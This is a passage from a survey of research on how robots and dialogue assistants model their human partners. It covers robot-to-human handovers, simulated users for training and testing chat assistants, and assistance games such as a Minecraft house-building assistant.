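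| Phase | What the robot may assume | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The person wants the object now | The person is busy and reaches late, or feels rushed |
| Meeting point | The person will reach to the planned place | The person reaches somewhere else, or something is in the way |
| Grasp | The person will hold the object in the predicted way | The person has to turn the object round before using it |
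| Release | A pull means that the person has a firm grip | An early tug or a knock makes the robot drop the object, or a person who doesn't pull can't get it |
| Withdrawal | The exchange is over | The person changes their mind or wants to hand something back, but the arm is already leaving |

### Where and how people reach

A robot doesn't need to predict where someone will reach if it always offers the object in the same place. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (Calvert, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 32 people in which a robot arm always stopped within 3 centimetres of a fixed point along each axis. The arm took four seconds to get there because its joints couldn't move faster, while a handover between two people usually takes about 1.2 seconds.

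On average, participants waited until the arm had stopped before they began to reach, 4.15 to 4.28 seconds after it set off, depending on the shape of its path. The robot let go at about 5.9 seconds. One of the 385 handovers counted as a failure, because the person used their left hand instead of their right. The 99.7% success rate therefore depended on people adapting to the robot, just as players in Cramped Room learned to keep a corner clear for the self-play agent. The handover participants didn't seem to mind, and rated their comfort at about 6 out of 7, but they had nothing else to do.

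Other robots estimate the meeting point as the person moves. In *Object Transfer Point Estimation for Fluent Human-Robot Handovers*, Nemlekar, Dutia and Li combine the places people preferred in an earlier study with the motion the robot observes. During the first 45% of the movement, the combined estimate was more accurate than either source alone. The robot's reach-to-grasp response took about 3.1 seconds, close to a human receiver's.

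How a person grasps an object depends on what they want to do with it. Someone about to drive in a nail holds a claw hammer differently from someone about to pull one out. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-generation model to produce pictures of several ways to hold an object for a given task. When the handover begins, the robot compares the person's hand with these pictures and picks the closest match. It then follows the hand as it moves but doesn't reconsider the grasp, because switching would make the robot's motion less smooth and predictable.

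The robot can't respond if the person changes their mind about how to hold the object. In the recordings, though, people's hands usually kept much the same shape until just before contact. A more common problem was that the robot could see the hand at the start of only 37 of 85 handovers.

Scheidemann and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one in a study where 12 people received 60 objects from each version of the robot. With the new method, people could use 16 objects without adjustment, compared with 6 with the earlier one. The number that needed a big adjustment, or that people couldn't use at all, fell from 26 to 14. Ratings of the robot's timing didn't differ significantly. The main complaints, at 76% each, were that the robot was slow to react and that it was unclear when it would let go.

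### How people pull

Many robots let go when the person pulls hard enough. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (*How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, 2023) tested such a rule with 68 people who had never physically interacted with the robot. The person and the robot filled a shelf together, and the robot sometimes failed on purpose. In eight of these cases, it held out the object at a fixed position and asked the person to take it back. It opened its gripper if the person pulled with at least 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. If the person had not pulled that hard after ten seconds, it opened anyway, and a large base on the gripper kept the object from falling.

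The participants took objects in three ways. Some pulled the object free within three seconds of touching it, as the researchers had expected. Others held on cautiously and took longer than three seconds to pull hard enough. The rest never pulled hard enough to trigger the release and had to wait for the timer. Some of them told the robot to let go, but this had no effect.

People also changed their behaviour from one handover to the next. Of the 68 participants, 27 switched between pulling and just holding, 17 switched between prompt and slow pulling, and 4 changed only the number of hands they used. The other 20 didn't change. Khanna and colleagues don't report how many changes went in each direction, so these figures don't show that people learned to pull. The robot's failures and its varying explanations of them may have affected what people did. But a robot that classified each person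 at the first handover would often have been wrong later.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this, because the robot can't tell from the strength of a pull whether the person has a firm grip. Suppose a cautious person pulls with 2 newtons, while somebody's elbow knocks the object with 4 newtons. With a threshold below 2, the cautious person can take the object, but the robot also drops it when the elbow hits. With a threshold above 4, the robot holds on when the elbow hits, but the cautious person can't take the object. With a threshold between 2 and 4, the robot drops the object when the elbow hits and the cautious person still can't take it.

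Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, solve this by having the robot test the grip before it lets go. The robot moves the object slightly up and down and measures how the person's hand resists. Its model of the contact has a separate slope for each direction:

$$f(u)=\begin{cases}w_{\text{up}}\,u & \text{if } u\geq 0,\\ w_{\text{down}}\,u & \text{if } u<0.\end{cases}$$

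Here $u$ is the vertical speed at which the robot tries to move, $f$ is the vertical force from the hand, and the two values of $w$ describe how strongly the hand resists upward and downward motion. A firm grip resists motion in both directions, but a hand that brushes the object from below resists only downward motion, so $w_{\text{up}}$ is close to 0.

The robot estimates these slopes with a probability distribution that it updates 200 times a second. It lets go only when it calculates a 99% probability that the person could support half the object's weight and also push with half a newton both upwards and downwards. In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, 97.5% of handovers succeeded, more than 30% higher than with either of two simpler rules. One of those rules let go when the measured force changed by more than a threshold. The method should also suit people who hold the object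 and wait, since they resist the robot's movement even if they never pull. A strong sideways push can still mislead the robot, because it tests only vertical resistance.

A robot can also tell a deliberate pull from a knock by how long it lasts. Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, trained a humanoid robot to hand over a box, using demonstrations with eight people. They compared a version that sensed only the current force on its fingertips with one that also received a summary of the last 0.9 seconds. On ten recorded episodes full of taps, shakes and pushes in the wrong direction, the predicted opening of the hands crossed the release threshold 51 times without the history and 3 times with it.

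That comparison used recordings, so nobody could react to the robot's mistakes. In a further study with ten participants, the full system used the force history and let its hands yield when the person pulled. It performed substantially better than versions that lacked either feature. But every training episode ended with a pull towards the person, so the robot may keep hold of the box if someone grips it and waits.

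### A crafting assistant that stopped watching

These studies mostly tested handovers one at a time. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested them during an hour of other work. Twenty people sat at a desk, put on protective equipment, glued together a wooden birdhouse and painted it. A mobile robot brought them materials in a basket and took away things they no longer needed.

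The robot's policy came from an earlier experiment in which a hidden human operator controlled the same robot through 565 handovers with 20 other people. The policy used the positions of a participant's head, arms and upper body to predict when the operator would have set off towards the desk, stretched out the robot's arm and pulled it back. It also chose whether to offer the basket on the left, in the middle or on the right. On data from the earlier experiment, its timing predictions were at least 98% accurate, and its predictions of the basket's position were 74% to 79% accurate.

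Handovers with the autonomous robot went much worse than these figures suggest. Technical problems reduced the data to 574 handovers from 16 participants. On average, an observer rated 46% of each participant's handovers as good, 37% as bad and 16% as neutral. One likely reason is that the accuracy test left out many uneventful moments, while a working robot has to avoid false alarms for a whole hour. The policy had also learned from people working with a skilled human operator, and people may behave differently with a clumsier partner.

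In the first stage, the most common error occurred as the robot withdrew. The robot moved in fixed sequences and checked its predictions only at certain points between them. Once it predicted that the transfer was complete, it began to pull back its arm and stopped monitoring the participant. If someone had taken an item and was about to put another in the basket, the robot could not stop to wait. Observers noted this type of error with 11 of the 20 participants, mainly when people tried to give and take objects in the same handover.

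Before leaving out the robot's option to pause while pulling back its arm, Tian and colleagues checked how often the operator had used it. The operator had paused in only 2.3% of handovers, so leaving it out seemed safe. But the operator probably waited until people had finished before starting to withdraw, and so rarely had to stop. An autonomous robot that sometimes withdraws too early needs to pause more often.

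Timing errors were the most common in the later stages, affecting 12 participants during assembly and 15 during painting. The robot interrupted people because it mistook movements such as gluing or painting for signs that they were ready. Six people said they felt rushed or that the robot seemed impatient. The robot also never offered the basket on its right, which was the participant's left. The operator had done so in only 2% of cases, and only one of the people in the training data was left-handed. The one left-handed participant in the new study was among the three who complained about where the robot held out the basket.

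On average, participants rated the human operator higher than the autonomous robot for fluency (3.89 against 3.53) and trust (4.10 against 3.54), and almost the same for safety. Different people took part in the two experiments, so some of the difference may come from the participants. But the operator also adapted to each person over the hour. The policy predicted where the operator would offer the basket with 92% accuracy in the first fifth of a session, but only 71% to 77% in the last three fifths, as the operator moved away from a general strategy.

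### Fixed, reactive and adaptive timing

In *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers* (2015), Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu studied how a robot should time its handovers when the receiver is busy. They first watched eight pairs of people unload a dish rack. When the receiver also had a puzzle to solve, the giver slowed down and, if necessary, waited, usually with the next dish ready in front of their body.

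They then had a robot arm pass dishes to people in three ways:

- The proactive robot fetched the next dish and held it out straight away, whether or not the person was ready.
- The reactive robot didn't fetch the next dish until the person had put away the last one and was idle.
- The adaptive robot used a camera to follow what the person was doing. If they took longer than 1.36 seconds to put a dish away, which was the average time for people without a puzzle, it slowed down and then waited partway through its movement.

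The analysis covered 24 people, who each worked with all three versions of the robot. When they only had to put the dishes away, they were faster than the robot, and its timing made no significant difference. In the harder task, they had to solve an arithmetic problem to learn where each dish belonged. The proactive robot then did best on measures of team performance, including completion time and each partner's idle time. The adaptive robot came second and the reactive robot last. But people rated the proactive robot as less fluent, aware and patient than the other two, which received similar ratings. One participant found it "stressful" to have the next plate waiting while still working on a problem.

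The proactive robot made the work faster but feel less fluent. The adaptive robot recovered part of that speed and kept the better ratings. The outside measures of fluency were misleading, because a person who has no time to rest looks fully engaged.

A later experiment found no such trade-off. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, asked eight people to take an object from a robot while walking along a passage. With the fixed method, they had to enter a set area, and the robot started to move once it detected their right hand. With the dynamic method, they could take the object anywhere along the passage, because the robot predicted their path from 1,000 recorded handovers between people. The average time fell from 6.9 to 3.2 seconds, even after the researchers subtracted a two-second detection delay from the fixed method. Comfort rose from 3.1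 to 4.3 out of 5.

The two experiments are compatible. People in the passage wanted the object as soon as possible and had nothing else to do, so a faster robot also saved them from waiting, whereas people doing arithmetic needed the robot to wait. Kim and colleagues changed the place and the timing together, so their result doesn't isolate the benefit of better timing.

The crafting sessions are closer to the dish-rack experiment. The human operator's handovers took longer on average than the autonomous robot's, but people rated them as more fluent. The operator waited longer at the storage desk and less beside the participant, who may have felt pressured by the waiting. The operator also needed about 28 handovers per session, compared with the autonomous robot's 36 or so, so slower handovers didn't necessarily make a session less efficient.

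*Learning to Assist* (2026) also found a trade-off in a more recent user study of robots that help a person without explicit commands. A version that planned further ahead was more efficient, but the results suggest that it was less sensitive to how people behaved during handovers. The robot sometimes had minor collisions with the person. The robot in the study by Marra and colleagues limits this problem by planning 1.6 seconds of movement and carrying out only the first half before it plans again. Meanwhile, a faster controller lets its hands yield to a pull.

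### Tasks longer than one handover

When people and robots share a longer task, the person's choices also affect what the robot should do several steps later. The planners that Carroll and colleagues tested in *Overcooked* chose a joint plan and expected the human to carry out half of it. In *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami instead treat the human as an agent the planner can't control. Their planner chooses only the robot's actions and prepares a response to each human action that its task model allows.

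In one planner's main example, a robot and a person cook pasta. The person may start by salting the water or by fetching the pasta from the next room, so the plan has a branch for each choice. If the person leaves, the robot can turn on the stove and salt the water. When the person returns, they can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted, so they may add more salt. The planner therefore tracks what the person is likely to believe. It can have the robot mention the salt, or wait to add it until the person is back and can watch.

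Preparing for every choice takes a lot of computation. If the person has $m$ options at each of $k$ turns, a complete plan has $m^k$ branches, so three options over ten turns give 59,049. A planner can reduce this by merging branches that lead to the same situation. For example, a person can do ten independent jobs in 3,628,800 orders, but there are only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of finished and unfinished jobs. Merging is harder when the planner also tracks the person's beliefs, because the robot needs a different plan if the person doesn't know that the water has been salted. Each yes-or-no fact that the person might be wrong about can double the number of situations. Favier and colleagues do this computation before the task begins, so it takes time and memory beforehand but doesn't delay the robot during the task.

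Even such a large plan covers only the actions in the planner's model of the human. It also requires that the person be cooperative and that only one partner act at a time. The planner doesn't estimate how rational or adaptable a particular person is. If the person decides to cook rice instead, the plan may have no branch for that.

Favier and colleagues tested the planner on 1,536 computer-generated problems in three settings, without human participants. It found a valid plan every time, while their earlier planner solved only 7.1% of the problems in which the human started with a false belief. False beliefs came up in more than 87.5% of the problems, but only 72.6% of the plans included a message from the robot. This fell to 68.1% when the robot could also delay its actions. The planner therefore ignored misunderstandings that didn't affect the task. These results show that the planner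 deals correctly with the humans in its own model, but not that real people behave like those modeled humans.

A robot can avoid most of this computation by waiting for the person to choose, but both may lose time. *DECAF* (2024), a system for assembling furniture, also treats the human as uncontrollable, but plans only for the robot and adapts to what the person does. Only the person can start a step that needs both of them, and the person must then wait for the robot to finish its current action. If the robot fails to detect what the person is doing, it stays idle.

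*Anticipate & Collab* (2024) uses a language model to predict which tasks will come next, and makes a new plan if the person's preferences change partway through. Collaboration reduced the time for a set of tasks by up to 25.3%. The tests included 50 trials for each of 16 combinations of starting positions, apparently with a simulated person.

In *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), Christen trained robots to take objects from simulated humans, first with recorded human movements and then with computer-generated ones. The generated movements allowed training with 100 times as many objects, and the robots became better at grasping unfamiliar objects in simulation. In a small study with real users, people couldn't tell whether a robot had trained with recorded or generated movements. This suggests that generated movements can replace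 recordings in training, but it doesn't show that either robot was easy to work with.

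## What do dialogue assistants wrongly assume that users will say and do?

A dialogue assistant relies on what a person will say, or leave unsaid, over a whole conversation, whereas a robot handing someone a hammer relies on a movement that takes a few seconds. If someone types "write a short email to my landlord about the heating", an assistant that drafts the email immediately is relying on them to have mentioned everything relevant, including any earlier complaints, to mean the same thing by "short" as it does, and to point out anything that is wrong. If it asks when the heating failed, it relies on the person to know and to answer. Advising them to attach photographs only helps if they do so.

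These expectations together form an assumed policy for the user, but real users often depart from it. They skim drafts, skip questions, follow only the easy parts of the advice, and leave things out because they don't know what matters.

### The paragraph about Spain

In an invented exchange, a job applicant pastes in a cover letter and asks the assistant to cut the paragraph about Spain. The assistant deletes it, but the applicant only wanted it shortened. Their two years of work in Madrid are their best qualification. They read only the first lines of the new version, reply that it looks great, and ask for a warmer ending. The assistant rewrites the ending, and the applicant sends the letter without the paragraph about Spain.

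The assistant first misread "cut", and then treated the lack of an objection as approval. Say that it initially gives a probability of 0.7 to "cut" meaning "delete". Let $s$ be the probability that a misunderstood applicant says nothing, and assume that an applicant who did want the deletion never objects. Then

$$P(\text{delete}\mid\text{no objection})=\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3\,s}.$$

If misunderstood applicants always object, $s$ is 0 and the probability rises to 1. If 60% of them say nothing, it rises only to about 0.80, and if none of them ever object, it stays at 0.7. Asking "delete it or shorten it?" would probably have resolved the ambiguity in one turn.

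Chat assistants usually generate a reply directly, without carrying out such a calculation or simulating the user's next message, so they only behave as if they held the assumption. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) attributes this behaviour to training methods that mostly reward each reply separately. These methods reward a finished draft immediately, while the benefit of a question comes later in the conversation. The paper's own system simulates users' future messages, but only during training. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) describes an assistant that plans explicitly, using a model of the user throughout the interaction.

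### Advice that a user may follow only in part

Dieckow and Murena's assistant can make suggestions but can't act. At each step, the user accepts the suggestion with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows their own policy, $\pi_u$. The user's behaviour is therefore a mixture:

$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid h)=\alpha\,\pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid h)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_u(a\mid s).$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ is the current state, $h$ is the history, and $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ is the assistant's policy for choosing suggestions. The probability $\alpha$ can depend on the history, but in the simplest case it is constant.

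In one example, the user can go left and finish with a reward of 0.5, or go right and face a second choice. At the second choice, going right earns 1 and going left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. Without advice, this user goes left at the start and earns 0.5. If they reached the second choice, they would pick at random and earn 0 on average.

An assistant that always suggests the best plan gives the user an average reward of

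$$(1-\alpha)\times0.5+\alpha\big[\alpha\times1+(1-\alpha)\times0\big]=\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\alpha^2.$$

This is more than 0.5 only if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. A user who accepts 80% of suggestions earns 0.74, but one who accepts 40% earns 0.46, less than they would have earned alone, because they sometimes follow the advice to start the harder route but don't complete it. The assistant should suggest that this user go left.

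To find the right advice, the assistant can treat the user's unreliability as part of the task, planning as if each suggestion leads to the suggested action with probability $\alpha$ and to the user's own choice otherwise. Dieckow and Murena state that this advice never leaves the user worse off on average than no advice, provided that the assistant knows both $\alpha$ and the user's policy.

An assistant that doesn't know them can keep a belief over both and update it after every action. But people often do what the assistant suggested for their own reasons. If a user accepts 30% of suggestions and would have chosen the suggested action half the time anyway, their action matches the suggestion in $0.3+0.7\times0.5=65\%$ of cases. An assistant that counted every match as acceptance would estimate $\alpha$ at 0.65 and wrongly recommend the harder route. Dieckow and Murena's update allows for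 both explanations of a match.

The method was tested with simulated users who had to reach a target on a grid while some landmarks attracted or repelled them. When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the assistant did about as well as one that knew the users' parameters. In a separate test, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often its user would accept suggestions. No people took part, and a real person's willingness to accept advice probably depends on how the last piece of advice turned out.

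### Who corrects whom in real conversations

Most chat assistants have no explicit user model to inspect, so the evidence comes from their behaviour. *Grounding* is what speakers do to establish that they understand each other, such as asking what a word meant. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares grounding in two logs of people talking to OpenAI's models, WildChat and Bing Chat, with grounding in MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a small sample of its labels against their own.

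| Share of turns | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rewords an earlier request | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies something | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies something | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that people clarified three times as often as language models, but that figure compares users with assistants in the same conversations. The human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the logs don't show that a person in the assistant's place would have clarified more often. The clearest difference is in how often users had to correct the assistant, though this may partly reflect differences between the collections' tasks.

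The assistants could at least respond to these corrections, but other users started again in a new session. Among returning WildChat users, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. These figures all leave out users who noticed no mistake. The job applicant's conversation would count as a success, because the only feedback was "great".

Problems also tended to cluster. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn addressed a misunderstanding was 12% at the start and 30% immediately after another such turn. Either an unresolved misunderstanding or a request that was difficult from the beginning could cause this.

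Shaikh and colleagues then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening messages. Some were clear requests, while others, such as a piece of code with no instructions, called for a question. The models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, responded appropriately to 96% of the clear requests but only 2% of the others. With a forecasting program to signal when it should ask, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached an overall accuracy of 54%, compared with an average of 23% for the unassisted models. But Shaikh and colleagues had used the same kind of program to select the test messages, which probably made the improvement look larger. They also didn't test whether users would welcome the questions.

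An assistant can say "I understand" without checking that it does. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 produced 83% fewer acknowledgements than people when it simulated their side of recorded conversations. But in the later logs, Shaikh and colleagues observed models acknowledging too much, which gave users a false sense that they had been clear.

### Shorthand with one partner

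People who keep referring to the same things develop shorthand, so they don't have to check the same meaning again. Researchers study this with *repeated reference games*, in which one player describes a picture and the other has to pick it out. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the human results and presents a model of how people learn each other's word meanings. A speaker may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and need only "martini" after three to six repetitions. If a new listener takes over, the speaker goes back to longer descriptions, because the shorthand was specific to the earlier pair.

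*Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) reported one of the early tests of models that handle both pictures and text. According to *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), the models in those early tests understood shortened descriptions nearly as well as people did but had trouble producing them.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. Players took turns describing ten abstract figures, five times each, for their partner to pick out, and learned after every turn whether the partner had chosen correctly. Between the first and last blocks, human pairs improved from 81% to 93% accuracy and shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6. GPT-5 pairs improved from 56% to about 99%, but their descriptions only shortened from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs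 started at 54% and reached only about 70%, with descriptions of around 30 words.

Both kinds of player could therefore form conventions, but not with each other. People mostly described a figure by what it resembled, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 usually mentioned its geometric parts. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, it was no more likely to reuse wording that had just worked than wording that had failed.

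Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons and keep its descriptions short. With this prompt, mixed pairs used about as few words as human pairs, but were still less accurate and reused fewer words. The researchers had refined the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5, which understood each other's short descriptions very well. Similarly, Hanabi agents trained by self-play scored highly with copies of themselves and poorly with other partners. The people may also have misjudged their partner, since 59% of those who played with the newly prompted GPT-5 thought it was human.

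The wording of a task can also change what a language model treats as natural. When Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals in the cat and dog game from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", the GPT models removed the barrier more often, even though the rewards were the same. Translating the game into German made two smaller models remove it less often. Two agents that read different descriptions of the same task may therefore expect different codes.

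In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed free conversation in a harder game. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to arrange the same baskets on their own screen. They played four rounds, with a new order each time. Pairs of people improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order and kept introducing new words for baskets it had already described. Some people asked for clarification, then apparently decided it was no use and gave up. An assistant that relies on users to correct it may therefore get fewer corrections as it becomes harder to work with.

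Accuracy also fell when two copies of GPT-5.2 played this game, from 92% to 77%, whereas GPT-5 pairs had improved in the game with abstract figures. Zeng and colleagues had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies fast. With low or medium reasoning, accuracy stayed above 90% in every round, though they ran each of these settings at most twice. Some of the decline may therefore come from losing track of the task rather than failing to form conventions. But reasoning may not be enough to produce shorthand, since Jones and colleagues had left some reasoning on and their GPT-5 pairs still wrote long descriptions. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) also reports that people shortened their descriptions by the second mention, while GPT-5 agents shortened theirs only a little.

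A model can learn to be brief if its training rewards brevity. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes speaker models that were trained with simulated listeners and rewarded when the listener chose correctly and the message was short. With human listeners, their messages became shorter and more successful over time. The model was always the speaker in these tests, so it never had to adopt a name that the person had proposed.

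### How a simulated user becomes the assumed policy

Training with simulated listeners is one case of a common method. Practising with people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to play the user. CollabLLM, the system of Wu and colleagues, scores a reply by what happens later in the conversation:

$$\text{MR}(m_j\mid t^h_j,g)=\mathbb{E}_{t^f_j\sim P(t^f_j\mid t_{1:j})}\,R^*(t_{1:j}\cup t^f_j\mid g).$$

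Here $m_j$ is the assistant's reply at turn $j$, $t^h_j$ is the conversation before that reply, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation including it, $t^f_j$ is a possible continuation, and $g$ is the user's goal. The function $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. It rewards success at the task and a high interactivity rating from another language model, and subtracts a penalty for length.

The assumed user is part of $P$, the distribution of continuations, just as the blueprint was part of SPARTA's rollouts. Wu and colleagues drew these continuations by prompting a language model to act as a user with goal $g$, and trained the assistant to prefer replies that worked well with this simulated user. After training, the assistant no longer simulates a user, but its replies still reflect how the simulated user behaved.

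In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%, compared with the same model before CollabLLM training. On a separate test, a version trained on coding tasks asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One participant in the writing study complained about having to repeat information.

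In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same reward and changed only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user. Another had learned to imitate the users in WildChat. The table shows the assistants' average scores, out of 100, with different simulated users.

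| Simulated user in the test | Before training | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Imitator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| New imitator, trained on later WildChat users | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training with the role-player added 20 points when the assistant was tested with the role-player, and about 12 with either imitator. But when 283 participants compared replies to their own writing requests, the assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the imitator won 58.1% against the untrained one and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player.

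Using a larger language model as the role-player didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger imitator did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user. A larger imitator can copy more of the variety in the recordings, including vague requests and withheld information.

These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM, whose assistant also trained with a role-played user and did better with people. But CollabLLM used a different base model and directly rewarded interactivity and brevity, and its simulator copied the style of the user's earlier messages. Training with a role-played user can evidently help if the reward is right. Suh and colleagues kept the reward fixed, so their study gives a cleaner estimate of the simulator's effect.

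### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers also use simulated users to test finished assistants. A common benchmark, τ-bench, has a language model play a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant in both cases. The table compares the people with the GPT-4o simulator.

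| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a real person might only say that they needed help with a return. People were more likely to complain when something went wrong, but simulators often politely tried another approach. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

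The people in this study were also role-playing from written instructions about what the customer wanted. Someone trying to recover their own money might be less patient. Zhou and colleagues measured politeness and uncertainty approximately, by counting words.

Imitating real users helped in the training experiment but not here. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on its similarity to people, and different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best general-purpose model scored 76.0, but UserLM-8B, which had learned from WildChat users, scored only 62.0. They attribute this to difficulty following complicated role instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulator trained to imitate users may therefore work well in open conversation, which is what it learned from, but poorly when it has to pursue a detailed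 goal.

Describing the differences to a simulator didn't solve the problem either. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users can make an assistant look better or worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the assistant's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. Changing the language model that played the user shifted the same assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer who tests only with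 simulated users learns least about how well the assistant works for these speakers.

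## Should an assistant read a person's actions as deliberate signals?

To interpret the applicant's silence in the cover-letter example, the assistant needed a belief about what the applicant might want and an estimate of how often a misunderstood applicant says nothing. Even an assistant that stays uncertain about its user's goal needs an estimate like this, because it learns about the goal from what the user does.

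The *assistance game* makes this explicit. It is a common-payoff game in which only the human knows the goal, and the assistant has to infer it. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the assistant gives to goal $\theta$ before the human acts. When the human takes action $a$ in state $s$, the new probability is

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,\hat\sigma(a\mid s,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,\hat\sigma(a\mid s,\theta')}.$$

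The partner model $\hat\sigma$ now specifies how the human would act for each possible goal $\theta$. The assistant is uncertain about $\theta$, but it treats $\hat\sigma$ as known. If $\hat\sigma$ is wrong, watching the person for longer may only make the assistant more confident in the wrong goal. For example, if it assumes that only coffee drinkers fill the kettle to the top, and a tea drinker does so every morning, it will become more confident each day that the person wants coffee.

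A designer can fix the human's policy in advance and compute the assistant's best response to it, or solve for both policies together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) takes the second approach, with algorithms that learn near-optimal policies for both the human and the assistant. This works when both players are programs, but a real person need not follow the policy computed for them, just as they need not follow an imposed convention.

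### Building a house from a plan the assistant can't see

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took the first route in *AssistanceZero*, using a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the plan of the house, which appears as a transparent overlay. Either player can place or break blocks, and the pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each incorrect change. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

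The assistant uses a neural network that predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to simulate and search through possible continuations. The network learns from games with a fixed human model, so that model shapes both how the assistant interprets the human's actions and how it predicts what will happen next, as the blueprint did in SPARTA.

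Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build houses as efficiently as possible, using the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and AlphaZero. Three were clones of recorded play, and three added search to a clone, using Jacob and colleagues' method of favouring human-like moves. The recordings covered 18 building sessions by five people, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant. In the table, a lower prediction error (cross-entropy) means that the model gave a higher probability to what people did when building alone. The two clones in the table learned from all 18 sessions.

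| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficient builder (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the efficient builders did worst. Those trained with a searching clone generally did best, although the plain clone predicted people's actions slightly better. One likely reason is that the plain clone built much more slowly than people do.

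The final assistant built about 26% of the house when paired with the searching clone, and reduced the number of blocks the simulated human placed or broke from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper built only 3%. A test with 16 people was more informative, because the final assistant had also trained with the searching clone. Each person built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the final assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human.

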